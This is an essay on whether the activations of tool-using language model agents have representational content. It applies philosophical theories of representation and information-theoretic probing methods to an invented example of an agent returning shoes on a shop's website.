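# Do the Internal States of Tool-Using Language Model Agents Represent Anything?

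## Tool-using agents and the question of content

A language model agent is a large language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model's text can trigger actions such as searching the web, clicking a button or changing a file. The software feeds the results back to the model as text or images, and the model continues from there. People use such agents to write software, search the web and shop.

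Every step inside the model is arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Researchers who study those numbers often describe them in mental terms, reporting that a model "represents" the truth of a statement or "encodes" the decision to use a tool before that decision appears in its output. Philosophers have debated for decades what it takes for a state of a brain or a machine to represent something, and most of their accounts require much more than a statistical correlation between the state and the thing. Whether anything inside a working agent meets those stricter standards is an open and partly empirical question.

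The property in dispute is called intentionality, which Dennett and Haugeland define in *Intentionality* as aboutness. A belief can be about icebergs, for example, but an iceberg isn't about anything. The term has no special connection with intending to do something.

### One turn of the loop

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), divides an agent into the language model and the "harness", the program that builds the model's input and carries out its requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

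The harness first assembles the model's input. In Codex, this contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on permissions and the agent's working folder, and finally the user's request. As the agent works, the harness adds past reasoning, tool calls and results. Here, "transcript" means the model's entire input at a given step.

Software then cuts the transcript into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small network then transforms the result. The vector for "bat" may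 begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The vectors at all these layers are the model's activations, and they are the main candidates for internal states that might be about something.

The model uses the topmost vector at the last token of the transcript to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again for the following token. The resulting tokens usually form a stretch of reasoning, followed by either a message to the user or a tool call.

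A tool call is only text. In Bolin's example, it is a request to run a command that prints the contents of a file. The harness runs the command, appends the reasoning, the call and the command's output to the transcript, and sends the transcript back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times in one turn. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call.

### A pair of shoes

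This discussion uses one invented example throughout. An agent has to return a pair of shoes through a shop's website. The shop pays refunds only while its return window is open; after that it offers an exchange. At step 3 the agent opens a page showing that the window is open. By step 6 the browser no longer displays that page. At step 7 the agent chooses between the "refund" and "exchange" buttons. Suppose researchers have recorded the model's activations over many runs of this task, and some pattern in the activations at step 7 varies with whether the window is open.

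The model's weights, the numbers set during training that govern how each layer transforms its input, are the same at every step, so they cannot carry anything from step 3 to step 7. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the model by itself therefore remembers nothing from one call to the next. They connect this with a familiar failure in which a model plays a board game against itself and pieces may vanish or appear between moves.

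The transcript does persist. Codex sends all of it with every request. Because the old transcript is an exact prefix of the new one, OpenAI's servers can reuse computation from the previous request. According to *Inside the Codex Agent Loop* (2026), a post on a developer's blog rather than OpenAI's own documentation, the servers keep the model's key-value state, the vectors that attention uses to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. So some activations from step 3 may still be in a computer's memory at step 7. But caching saves money without adding information, because the same weights applied to the same transcript would produce the same vectors again, apart from rounding differences.

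This makes an agent's memory rather unlike an animal's. A bird that has hidden food and flown off can no longer see the place, but its brain keeps some trace of it. An agent that seems to remember the returns page at step 7 may still have the page's full text in its input, even though the page is no longer open in the browser.

The model may also no longer have the full transcript. When a transcript exceeds the limit on what a model can take in, the harness shortens it. Codex replaces the long transcript with a smaller list of items, which Bolin calls compaction. In an early version, the model wrote a plain summary. The newer version includes an encrypted item that, in his words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Bolin assumes here much of what philosophers would want to see argued. In both versions, if compaction happens between steps 3 and 7, the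 choice of button depends on what remains in the replacement.

### Vehicle and content

The encyclopedia article *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for other things, often things outside it. A representation's content is what it represents, and its vehicle is the physical event or structure that carries that content. In the shoe case, the candidate vehicle is the activation pattern, and the candidate content is that the return window is open.

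Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, ties content to accuracy. A state has content if and only if it represents things as being a certain way. Such a state therefore has a "satisfaction condition", the condition under which it represents accurately. A pattern with no content is neither accurate nor inaccurate. If the shoe pattern has the content that the window is open, it is accurate when the window is open and inaccurate when the window is shut.

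Egan illustrates the division of labour with an adding machine, in which two physical states cause a third. One mapping pairs the physical states with numerals, and a second pairs the numerals with numbers, so that the states for 2 and 3 lead to the state for 5. Only the physical states cause anything. The same is true of an agent, where one set of activations produces the next by multiplication and addition, and one could in principle follow the whole process down to the word "refund" without mentioning shoes or shops. This is why Egan's demand that an appeal to representations should not be idle matters. Someone who attributes content to an activation pattern needs to explain what the attribution is good for.

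Martínez separates the question of whether a state is a representation at all from the question of what it represents if it is one. For place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a certain spot, the second question is why their activity should represent places and not days of the week. Evidence can bear on either question without settling the other. Everyone might agree that the shoe pattern represents something and still disagree over whether it represents the shop's policy or a sentence on a page.

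On the common view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, signposts, pictures and words seem to be about things only because of the minds that produce them. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which discusses language models, contrasts intrinsic intentionality, where the aboutness is internal to the state and the content means something to the subject itself, with derived intentionality, which people confer by interpreting. An agent's transcript clearly has the derived kind. The word "refund" in a tool call means refund because English speakers use it that way, and it would mean the same if a random-number generator had produced it by chance. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a passage that *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses, trace the meaning of words back to the beliefs, intentions and concepts of the people who use them. If they are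 right, fluent output cannot by itself show that anything inside the model has content of its own.

It is harder to say whether activations have content, because no community of speakers uses them as words. In Martínez's example, an onlooker can learn a tree's age from the rings in its stump, but nothing in the tree reads the rings, so they represent nothing to the tree. A researcher who decodes "window open" from an activation pattern has so far shown only that an onlooker can get information from it. Many philosophers would want to know whether some other part of the agent reads the pattern, or at least uses it.

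### Loose and strict uses of "representation"

Much of the disagreement about language models comes from the word "representation". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort their fields' uses of the word into three levels.

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it statistically depends on. This usage is common in machine learning, where any intermediate activation counts as a representation of the input. The standard is very easy to meet. A person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and causes and effects represent each other. A state also represents everything it reliably correlates with, so if the shop prints its "open" notices in green, the shoe pattern represents the window, the wording and the colour. Level 1 also provides no way to identify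 errors, because a statistical dependence can fail to hold but can't be mistaken.

Level 2 adds that the information must be useful for the system's goals, or in a format the system could use, or both. Information about the texture of a maze's walls, for example, is of little use to a rat that can't climb them. The output of the retina contains information about which objects are in view, but in a tangled form that needs much more processing before a simple decoder could extract it. Level 3 requires that the system use the state, so that the state affects later processing or behaviour. For language models, Baker and colleagues hold that researchers can establish a Level 3 representation only by intervening on the internal state and showing that the output changes predictably.

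They decline to rank the levels because they think each serves different research projects. That seems partly right, and it resolves some disagreements. An engineer who says that a middle layer represents the return window and a philosopher who denies it may both be correct, one at Level 1 and the other at Level 3. But it does not follow that any level will do when the question is whether a state has content of its own. Egan, following the philosopher William Ramsey, says that a theory of representation should not include lots of things that are clearly not representations, and Level 1 includes heart rates. Even Level 3 leaves some requirements unmet. Martínez wants a theory to allow for representations of things that do not exist, and of distant things rather than the nearest link in the causal chain. For example, activity in a colour area of the brain should represent the yellow of a taxi,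 not activity in the area that feeds it.

### How researchers look inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations, without changing the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the method and its main limit, which is that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In the shoes example, researchers would label recorded runs "open" or "closed", train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) applies probes to agents this way, reading the internal state immediately before each action.

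In an intervention, researchers change activations during a run to test whether behaviour changes as it should if they have the supposed content. One common form is activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run into another, for example from a run with the window closed into a run with the window open.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, with no retraining. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), the researchers find a representation associated with the decision to call a tool, use steering to inject or suppress it, and examine how the reasoning that follows changes. Work of this sort assumes that a high-level concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) calls this the linear representation hypothesis and relies on it to change which tool a model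 picks.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express each activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which features do not consistently beat simple linear methods at probing tasks, so they are not automatically a better guide to what a model holds.

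### What each condition asks of the shoe pattern

Philosophers have proposed many conditions on representation, seven of which matter most for agents. Several appear on a list of constraints by Mark Rowlands, who ties representation to action. The following questions apply the seven conditions to the activation pattern in the shoe case.

- Information: does the pattern differ reliably between runs in which the return window is open and runs in which it is closed?
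- Use: would switching the pattern from its "open" form to its "closed" form at step 7 turn a choice of "refund" into a choice of "exchange"?
- Function: did training shape the pattern because it keeps track of something, and is that something the shop's policy or only the words on the page?
- Misrepresentation: if the window has closed since step 3 and the pattern is still in its "open" form, is the pattern wrong about the window, or was it never about the window?
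- Decouplability: can the pattern go on standing for the open window at step 7, when the page that announced it is gone?
- Combination: can the pattern join with others, such as one for what the customer wants, to produce choices that fit the two together?
- Explanatory value: does the statement that the pattern is about the return window explain anything about the choice of button that a description of the computation leaves out?

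## Theories that tie representation to action

Most philosophers who try to explain representation start by asking how the world affects an internal state, but a smaller group starts by asking what the state does for the creature that has it. The second approach is attractive for language model agents because they click, search and edit, and then have to work with the results.

Gładziejewski, a critic of theories that tie representation to action, gives a good account of them in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*. He reports that Mark Bickhard, a leading proponent, likens the usual picture of representation to a signet ring pressed into wax. In this picture, the world is the ring, the representation is the impression, and content consists in the match between them. Two other proponents, Michael Anderson and Gregg Rosenberg, complain that theories based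 on this picture are "input-focused".

Gładziejewski distinguishes the claim that representations serve to guide action, which hardly anyone denies, from the stronger claim that guiding action is what makes something a representation. By analogy, cars enable people to cover long distances, but this isn't what makes them cars, because other vehicles do it too. Bickhard, Anderson and Rosenberg all make the stronger claim. Mark Rowlands, whose constraints supplied several of the seven questions about the shoe pattern, makes a different and in one way more radical claim, that some actions are themselves representational.

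### Rowlands's deeds

Rowlands (2006) begins *Body Language* by objecting that philosophers have modelled representation on the word. A word is distinct from what it stands for, so the problem becomes how an item inside the head can refer to something outside it. Rowlands suspects that framing the problem this way may have made it insoluble. In a review of the book, Gallagher (2007) lists the features of a representation on the word model: it is inside the subject, lasts for some identifiable time, refers to something other than itself, needs interpretation, and is passive, in that a situation calls it up or the subject does something with it.

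A researcher who followed Rowlands would look for content in a language model agent's behaviour as well as in its internal states. Because these agents take in and produce words, it is especially tempting to think of their representations as words too. A researcher who finds an activation pattern that varies with the return window will naturally label it "window open", as though it were a word in an inner language.

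Rowlands begins by distinguishing three kinds of act. Intentional actions are the familiar kind, such as catching a ball. Sub-intentional acts, a category from the philosopher O'Shaughnessy, are idle movements of the tongue or fingers that people make without noticing, for no reason or purpose. Rowlands places pre-intentional acts, or deeds, between these two. Deeds are "on-line, feedback-modulated adjustments that take place below the level of intention" and that together help to carry out an existing intention. Examples are the positioning of the fingers when someone catches a fast ball and the separate finger movements of a pianist playing Chopin.

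Rowlands is interested in deeds because they differ from ordinary actions in how they relate to intentions. *Understanding the 'active' in 'enactive'* (Rowlands, 2007) gives the example of a man patting his head while rubbing his stomach. On the standard theories, his movements are an action only because they are suitably related to something like an intention. The number of actions also depends on his intentions, so he performs one action if he has a single intention to do both, and two if he has two intentions at once. A deed is not tied to an intention of its own in this way, because people cannot intend to do something when they have no idea what it is or that they are doing it. So if a deed has content, it did not inherit that content from an intention.

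Rowlands's main example in the book is an experiment by Alfred Yarbus, who recorded people's eye movements while they looked at a painting of six women and a male visitor who has just arrived. Yarbus gave the viewers different tasks, such as judging the people's ages, remembering their clothes, or estimating how long the visitor had been away. The path of the viewers' eyes across the painting varied systematically with the task, and those judging ages looked mostly at faces. The viewers had not decided to move their eyes along these paths and were not aware of doing so.

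The 2007 paper uses a study of cricket by Land and MacLeod, who filmed the eye movements of three batsmen facing a bowling machine at 25 metres per second. All three looked at the ball as it left the machine, then moved their eyes ahead to where they expected it to bounce and kept them there until about 200 milliseconds after the bounce. The best player, a professional, followed the ball smoothly for more of its flight. Sudden eye jumps, called saccades, made up about 48% of the shift in his gaze before the bounce, compared with 69% for a good amateur and 77% for a weak one. The weak player also took at least 200 milliseconds to start his saccade, so with a fast enough ball he would have missed seeing the bounce.

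### Five constraints

To argue that such movements are representational, Rowlands uses a list of five constraints that he takes to be generally accepted.

- Informational: the item carries information about some feature of the environment, which he equates with tracking it.
- Teleological: the item has the proper function of tracking the feature that produces it, or of enabling an organism or other user to achieve something by tracking it. A proper function is what something is supposed to do, given the history that explains why it is there.
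- Misrepresentation: the item can get the feature wrong.
- Decouplability: the item can occur and guide behaviour when the feature it is supposed to track is absent.
- Combinatorial: the item occurs as part of a wider representational framework, never in isolation.

Rowlands concedes that some of these conditions are controversial and that they conflict on some readings. But he thinks that if anything is representational, something that meets all five conditions is.

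Rowlands puts most weight on function in the case of the batsman's eye movements. Players learn by trial and error to look ahead to the bounce. A player does this today because in the past he kept track of the ball when he did it and lost track when he didn't. This history gives the eye movements the function of tracking the ball's path. They can therefore be wrong, because the ball may take a different path from the one they are supposed to track. Rowlands also argues that the movements are decouplable because eyes and ball can vary independently, although Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, denies that being wrong is enough for decoupling. The movements meet the combinatorial constraint because the path breaks down into parts. Rowlands also says that they carry as much information about the ball as an inner representation would.

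On this treatment, the five constraints reduce to about three. Anything with the right kind of function can misrepresent, and anything that can misrepresent is decouplable in Rowlands's sense, so only information, function and combination remain as separate constraints.

Rowlands (2012), in *Representing Without Representations*, argues that the problem of representation would remain even without the inner representations that philosophers devised to solve it. Gallagher quotes him describing the problem as one of explaining "our normative grip on the world". If someone believes that it is raining, then it should be raining, and if it isn't, the belief is mistaken. Rowlands thinks that behaviour can have this normative grip without getting it from an inner state. He therefore calls deeds representational but not representations, because he reserves that noun for things that also explain behaviour.

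### Is the appeal to action circular?

Rowlands needs deeds to escape a dilemma facing anyone who wants to explain representation in terms of action. He also sets out this dilemma in *The Normativity of Action* (2006). If something counts as an action only because of an intention, the explanation presupposes content, since intentions have content. If an action is a mere movement, with no content involved, it can affect things in the world but can't be right or wrong about them.

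Rowlands's test case is Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's theory of perception. On their view, seeing a bottle is largely a matter of knowing how visual input would change if the eyes moved, for example up towards the narrow neck. They call this practical knowledge, like knowing how to drive a car. But Rowlands points out that their explanations nearly always mention knowledge that something would happen, which is already representational. The eye movements raise the same problem if they count as actions in the ordinary sense. Someone could avoid this circularity by saying that the movements only help an inner representation do its job and represent nothing themselves. Rowlands replies that the appeal to action then doesn't explain how the inner representation got its content.

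The same dilemma arises for an agent that clicks "refund". If the click counts as an action because the agent intends to get the customer's money back, the intention already has content, which is what needed explaining. If the click is only text that causes a change on the shop's server, nothing about it seems accurate or inaccurate.

Rowlands's solution is an action that is representational in its own right. He thinks deeds qualify because their content doesn't come from an intention. One reason to doubt that they fully meet his requirements is that deeds serve an earlier intention by definition, and in Yarbus's experiment the path of viewers' eyes over a painting depended heavily on what they were trying to find out. Rowlands can answer that the intention sets the goal but leaves open how the eyes will reach it. This seems right for the batsman but is less clear for the viewers of the painting,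 because whether their eye movements concern faces or clothes appears to depend on the question they are trying to answer.

The other doubt is about the source of the norm. Rowlands insists that "no amount of causal impingements can add up to representation". Yet the batsman's eye movements get their function from a series of causes and effects, in which some attempts failed, others succeeded, and the player kept doing what worked. If a history like that can make an eye movement right or wrong, it could presumably do the same for a state inside the head. Rowlands might accept this, since he claims only that inner states are not the only things that represent. But then his escape from the dilemma depends more on function than on action, and an agent's activations could be representational for the same reason as its clicks.

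### Bickhard: content as what an action presupposes

Bickhard derives the norm from survival. Living things last only as long as they keep themselves far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state into which everything drifts if nothing maintains it. A candle flame also maintains itself, by vaporising the wax it burns, but it can do so in only one way and under one set of conditions. Organisms can switch between ways of maintaining themselves as conditions change. In one of Bickhard's examples, a bacterium swims on when it is moving towards more sugar and tumbles when it is moving towards less. Each action succeeds under the conditions in which it helps keep the bacterium alive.

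More complex organisms usually have several actions open to them and need a way to select one. According to Bickhard, they have internal states he calls indications of interactive potentialities. Certain circumstances produce such a state, and the state makes a certain action available. The action "dynamically presupposes" the conditions it needs to succeed, and the content of the state is that these conditions hold. Gładziejewski suggests that in the simplest cases this content is something like "Circumstances affording action X, now". Bickhard builds representations of lasting objects and abstract things out of these simple ones. He also counts it as an advantage of his theory that an organism can discover an error when its action fails.

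Suppose a state at step 7 of the shoe task makes the "refund" click available. On this theory, its content would be everything the click needs to succeed. The return window must be open, the shop must still have a record of the order, and the customer's login must not have expired. This content goes well beyond "the window is open", and none of it has to be recorded in the activations.

A more basic obstacle is that the agent's survival does not depend on the click. If it presses the wrong button, the shop refuses the request, the harness returns an error message, and the model's weights do not change. Taken literally, Bickhard's theory implies that the agent's actions have no success conditions of their own, and so that its states have no content. One could replace survival with reward during training, so that an action succeeds when it is the kind of action that training reinforced. This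 amendment is reasonable, but it moves the theory close to Rowlands's, because the norm now comes from a history of learning.

### Anderson and Rosenberg: representation as guidance

Anderson and Rosenberg say that a mental token T represents an entity E for a subject S if and only if S standardly uses tokens of that type to guide what it does with respect to E. Several terms in this definition have technical meanings.

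A token guides an action when its features become available to the systems that choose between actions, or between ways of carrying one out. A subject standardly uses tokens of a type if it uses them because of a lasting conscious preference or a conditioned reflex. Acting with respect to E requires three conditions. First, the action must be open to rational interpretation, with a reason behind it. Second, it must unfold as if the subject were assuming that the token carries information about E. Third, the subject must expect the action to change E and must monitor E through feedback while acting.

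Gładziejewski illustrates the theory with a creature that only approaches some things and avoids others. One component sends "approach" or "avoid" commands to its limbs, and another, D, determines which command is sent. If the creature normally uses one state of D to approach food, that state represents food, with a content like "Food here, now".

Anderson and Rosenberg intend the definition to cover artificial systems as well as natural ones. It also covers purely cognitive actions, so a pattern could qualify by guiding a step of reasoning. But it has an odd consequence in the shoe case. Pressing "refund" is supposed to change the status of the customer's order, and the agent checks the order when the next page loads. The click doesn't change the return window. A pattern that guides the click might therefore be about the order, perhaps presenting it as refundable, even if the pattern's activity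 depends on the window. A probe trained on the labels "open" and "closed" wouldn't reveal this, because it can only sort runs by those labels.

The feedback requirement is also hard to apply to agents. In Anderson and Rosenberg's account, monitoring is continuous, as when a hand closes on a cup, whereas an agent usually sees one page before its click and another after. If this is too little feedback, most clicks do not meet the definition. A long series of searches, in which each result affects the next query, is closer to what they describe.

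### Action-oriented representations

Andy Clark and Michael Wheeler place representations inside the system but hold that they serve action. On Gallagher's account of their idea, an action-oriented representation is a temporary map of a creature's surroundings, drawn from the creature's own position to serve the action it is performing. A creature with such a map knows how to get around without needing a neutral picture of its environment. Wheeler writes that "how the world is is itself encoded in terms of possibilities for action".

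Clark treats action-oriented representations as more or less the same as Ruth Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe a situation and direct a response to it at once. Wheeler thinks they only direct the response. *Action representations in robotics*, a survey by Zech, Renaudo and colleagues (2018), quotes Pete Mandik's definition of this directive role. On the usual view, a state represents a thing if the state's function is to be caused by that thing. Mandik adds that a state can also represent a thing if its function is to cause that thing.

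The shoe pattern could therefore mean that the window is open, something like "press refund", or both. If every recorded run with an open window ended in a refund, no probe could distinguish these possibilities. The remedy is to include runs in which the window is open but the customer prefers an exchange. In those runs, the pattern should keep its "open" form if it only describes the window, and change if it only directs the click. A pattern that does both would be harder to identify, because it might also disappear when the customer doesn't want a refund.

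The way an agent uses the screen offers a more natural candidate. Before a click, the model has to produce the coordinates of a point on the current screenshot. A state that held the position of the "refund" button as the place to press would be temporary, relative to the agent's present view, and useful for almost nothing but that one click. This is close to what Clark and Wheeler had in mind.

### The job description challenge

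Gładziejewski's main objection is that theories of this kind count far too many things as representations. He borrows the "job description challenge" from William Ramsey's book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Under this test, anyone who calls an internal state a representation must show how it functions as one in the mechanism, for instance by standing in for something as a map stands in for a city. If it doesn't function as one, we can describe what the state causes without calling it a representation.

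Ramsey argues that a state does not pass the test just because it responds reliably to something. Neuroscientists often say that a neuron represents a stimulus because it fires reliably when the stimulus is present. But a gun's firing pin also moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and it is there because it does so. The pin only passes on the effect of the pull, and nobody thinks it represents the pull.

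Gładziejewski argues against Bickhard using a simulated creature that Randall Beer described in 2003. A small neural network, shaped by artificial evolution, controlled the creature so that it caught falling circles and avoided falling diamonds. Beer found no model of the surroundings in the network, and no state that tracked only circles or only diamonds, so he concluded that it contained no representations. Bickhard's theory, however, counts activity in the network's middle layer as representational, because it precedes and can cause each catch or escape, and catches and escapes have conditions of success. Bickhard could say that the content is implicit in the whole arrangement, but Gładziejewski replies that this assumes the point in dispute. He sees nothing left for content to explain once we know which actions a state leads to and when they succeed.

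Gładziejewski thinks Anderson and Rosenberg supply their own counterexample. Neurons in the optic tectum, part of a frog's brain, respond to small, dark, moving things and make the frog snap at them. Anderson and Rosenberg call this representation. They point out that one link in the chain can occur without another, since the frog will also snap at bits of paper. And if a surgeon removes the tectum on one side, the nerve eventually grows into the other side, and the frog then snaps at the mirror image of the fly's position. Gładziejewski replies that bits of paper share the features that set off the reflex, and that an electrician can reverse a light switch without turning it into a representation. He also doesn't think it helps that the frog might detect its failures, since a failed action reveals a false representation only if a representation was guiding it.

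In 2009 Anderson conceded part of the point, writing with Anthony Chemero that all representations guide action, but not everything that guides action is a representation. Gładziejewski reasonably asks what else is needed for something to count as a representation.

Gładziejewski's own answer is a two-factor theory, which he introduces with three people crossing an unfamiliar city. One follows a local, another follows a trail of red balls, and the third uses a map. Something guides each of them, but only the map is a representation. The person with the map succeeds because the map's layout is similar to that of the streets, and would get lost if it weren't. For Gładziejewski, a state is a representation when it guides action and its success in doing so depends, non-accidentally, on such a structural similarity. Correlation alone is not enough, because the frog's neurons already have that.

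This standard would be hard for the shoe pattern to meet. The pattern has only two forms, "open" and "closed", so it has almost no structure that could resemble anything. Even if switching it turned every refund into an exchange, it would be in the same position as the frog's neurons. A family of patterns ordered by the number of days left in the return window would be a better candidate, if the agent used that order to compare deadlines and made mistakes when researchers scrambled it.

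But requiring structural similarity may be too demanding. Gładziejewski's list of things that everyone recognises as representations includes sentences alongside maps and fuel gauges. The sentence "returns close on Friday" doesn't resemble a deadline the way a map resembles a city. He could reply that people interpret sentences, whereas an inner state has no such reader. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether one part of a mechanism could use another part's states as arbitrary symbols. Structural similarity seems better as evidence of representation than as a requirement for it.

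Rowlands asks for more than guidance, so the objection doesn't apply to him directly. Still, the firing pin may meet several of his conditions. It carries information about the trigger and has the function of responding to it. If the gun goes off when someone drops it, the pin has moved without a pull, which might count as both misrepresentation and decoupling on Rowlands's undemanding reading. Only the combinatorial constraint clearly excludes the pin. Anyone who applies his list to an agent should therefore look for evidence of combination, and should be wary of the argument that any complex behaviour meets the constraint because it has parts.

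### Tool calls as deeds

Rowlands wrote about eyes and hands. The following application to software agents is not his, and it starts with the small actions an agent takes toward a larger goal. Suppose the agent has to find the shop's returns policy before step 3. It scrolls to the bottom of the home page, where shops usually put such links, but finds nothing. It then searches the site for "returns", gets a page about delivery, and tries again with "refund deadline".

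The scroll is much like the batsman's jump to the bounce point, since both movements go to where something ought to be, based on what has worked before. The distance of the scroll varies with the layout of the page, so it carries information about that layout. If training reinforced runs in which the agent found what it needed, scrolling to the bottom may have acquired the function of locating links of this kind. At a shop that puts its policy somewhere else, the scroll would then misrepresent where the policy is, and it would have occurred even though its target was absent from the bottom of the page. Scrolls, searches and clicks also combine into longer routines. There is a fair case that the scroll is representational on Rowlands's terms, provided that training did shape it in this way.

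Deeds take place below the level of intention, but an agent often writes out its plan before acting, for example "I should scroll down to find the returns link". If that reasoning expresses an intention, the scroll looks more like an ordinary intentional action than a deed, and any content it has may come from the plan. The details that the plan leaves out are better candidates for deeds, such as the exact distance of the scroll, the coordinates of the click, or the choice of "deadline" over "period" in the reworded query. These details correspond to the positions of the catcher's fingers.

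Rowlands's definition also requires a deed to serve an earlier intention. The customer certainly has one, to return the shoes, but it is much less certain that the agent does. If it doesn't, the definition would have to be broadened so that the agent's scrolls could serve the customer's intention instead.

In one respect, agents fit these theories better than people do. Gallagher objects that when the shape of a hand matches the shape of the thing it is reaching for, the match is information only for an onlooker. Tree rings raise the same difficulty. But an agent's tool calls go into the transcript, which the model processes at the next step, so they can inform the agent's later behaviour whether or not anyone is watching. For example, when the model writes the query "refund deadline", the failed query "returns" is still in the transcript and may be part of the reason the new query is different.

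None of this would show that any activation pattern has content. Rowlands's theory attributes content to the behaviour, so someone could accept that the scroll is representational while thinking that the vectors merely cause it.

### Borrowing the constraints for activations

Testing the activations means using Rowlands's constraints without adopting his view of deeds, which he doesn't seem to rule out. He states the constraints for any representational item and presents them as widely shared among philosophers who want a naturalistic account of representation. When he argues that eye movements carry information, he compares them with inner representations as philosophers have traditionally understood them. The constraints can therefore apply to activation vectors too, even though he listed them to argue that deeds such as eye movements can represent.

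The action-centred theories do affect what a vector must do to count as a representation. The teleological constraint requires a user that achieves something by means of the item, so some later part of the computation has to use the pattern, and training has to have kept the pattern because using it helped. The theories also suggest that the topmost vector at the last token of the transcript is a good place to look, because it is the last internal state before the agent commits to part of a tool call. But a pattern found there may carry more information about the button than about the window, for the reason that Clark and Wheeler's disagreement brings out. Patterns in earlier layers, or at the tokens of the returns page, are more likely to describe the shop.

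Suppose researchers switch the pattern from "open" to "closed" at step 7 and the agent presses "exchange". Anderson and Rosenberg would take this as strong evidence that the pattern guides the action, but they would still have to settle whether the pattern is about the window or the order. Someone applying Rowlands's constraints would ask what training had selected the pattern for and whether it combines with other states. Gładziejewski would ask whether the pattern has any structure that matches the shop's policy. If it had only two forms, he would class it with the frog's neurons.

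## Information: what can be read from an agent's activations

All of these tests assume that the activation pattern varies with the return window in the first place. That is the weakest of the seven conditions, and unlike most of the others it has an exact definition. Let z be the fact of interest, here whether the window is open, and let R be the model's activations at step 7. The mutual information between them is

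I(R;z) = H(z) − H(z|R)

H(z) is the entropy of z, which measures how uncertain someone would be about z without seeing the activations. It equals −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where the sum is over the possible values of z. H(z|R) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the activations. Both are measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If the window is open in half of the recorded runs and the activations always reveal whether it is open, they carry one bit about the window. If the activations have the same distribution whether the window is open or closed, they carry no information about it.

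### From accuracy to bits

Nobody can calculate H(z|R) directly, because that would require knowing how often each possible activation vector goes with an open window. But Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that a probe can put a limit on it. A probe gives a probability to each answer. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one, and this average can't fall below H(z|R). So

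I(R;z) ≥ H(z) − (the probe's cross-entropy)

A bad probe may miss information that is in the activations, so its failure doesn't show that the information is absent. A better probe gives a tighter bound on how much information the activations contain.

Suppose that the window is open in half of the shoe runs. A probe is right in 90% of new runs, whether the window is open or closed, and always gives its answer a probability of 90%. Its cross-entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The initial uncertainty is 1 bit, so the probe removes only about half of it, and the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about the window.

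### The transcript already has the answer

Now suppose that researchers train another classifier on the words of the transcript, without running the model, and that it is right 88% of the time. By the same calculation, it extracts about 0.47 bits, only 0.06 fewer than the probe on the activations. The main difficulty in probing agents is that the probe may be doing little more than recovering a phrase from the transcript. In this example, the model computes its activations from a transcript that still contains the returns page's statement that the window was open.

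In one sense, an agent's activations can't contain more information than its transcript. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing data can lose information but can't create it. Pimentel and colleagues apply this to BERT, an earlier language model, and conclude that its internal vectors contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. Likewise, at step 7, an agent's activations can't contain more information about the return window than the transcript does. The model's weights can't add any, because they are the same in every run.

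Pimentel and colleagues think their result casts doubt on whether probing makes sense at all. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, conclude that mutual information is the wrong measure. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because mutual information puts no limit on the work needed to extract the topic. They prefer to measure usable information. For a chosen family V of probes, such as all linear ones, they define the remaining uncertainty H_V(z|R) as the lowest expected cross-entropy that a probe in the family can reach. On this measure, a computation can add information by making a fact easier to extract.

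This seems the better measure for agents. Suppose the returns page gives a delivery date and a 30-day limit but never says "open". The transcript still contains enough information to answer the question, but a linear classifier on its word counts will struggle because the answer requires subtracting dates. If a linear probe on the activations succeeds, the model has probably done most of that calculation. Facts that the transcript only implies are therefore much better targets for a probe than facts it states.

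### Control tasks and conditional probing

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself rather than by reading information already in the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. As Belinkov explains, these tasks have randomised labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Selectivity tends to be high for linear probes and low for more complex ones.

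Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend them. A version for the shoe case might give each shop a random label and keep it for every run there. If a probe scores 90% on the return window and 85% on the random labels, it can evidently distinguish shops. It may then have predicted the return window correctly by learning which shops usually had theirs open.

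Pimentel and colleagues reject this concern and recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on mutual information. That follows if the aim is to estimate mutual information. But if the aim is to find out what the agent's own computation has made available, a probe that does a lot of computation makes it hard to tell how much of the result came from the agent.

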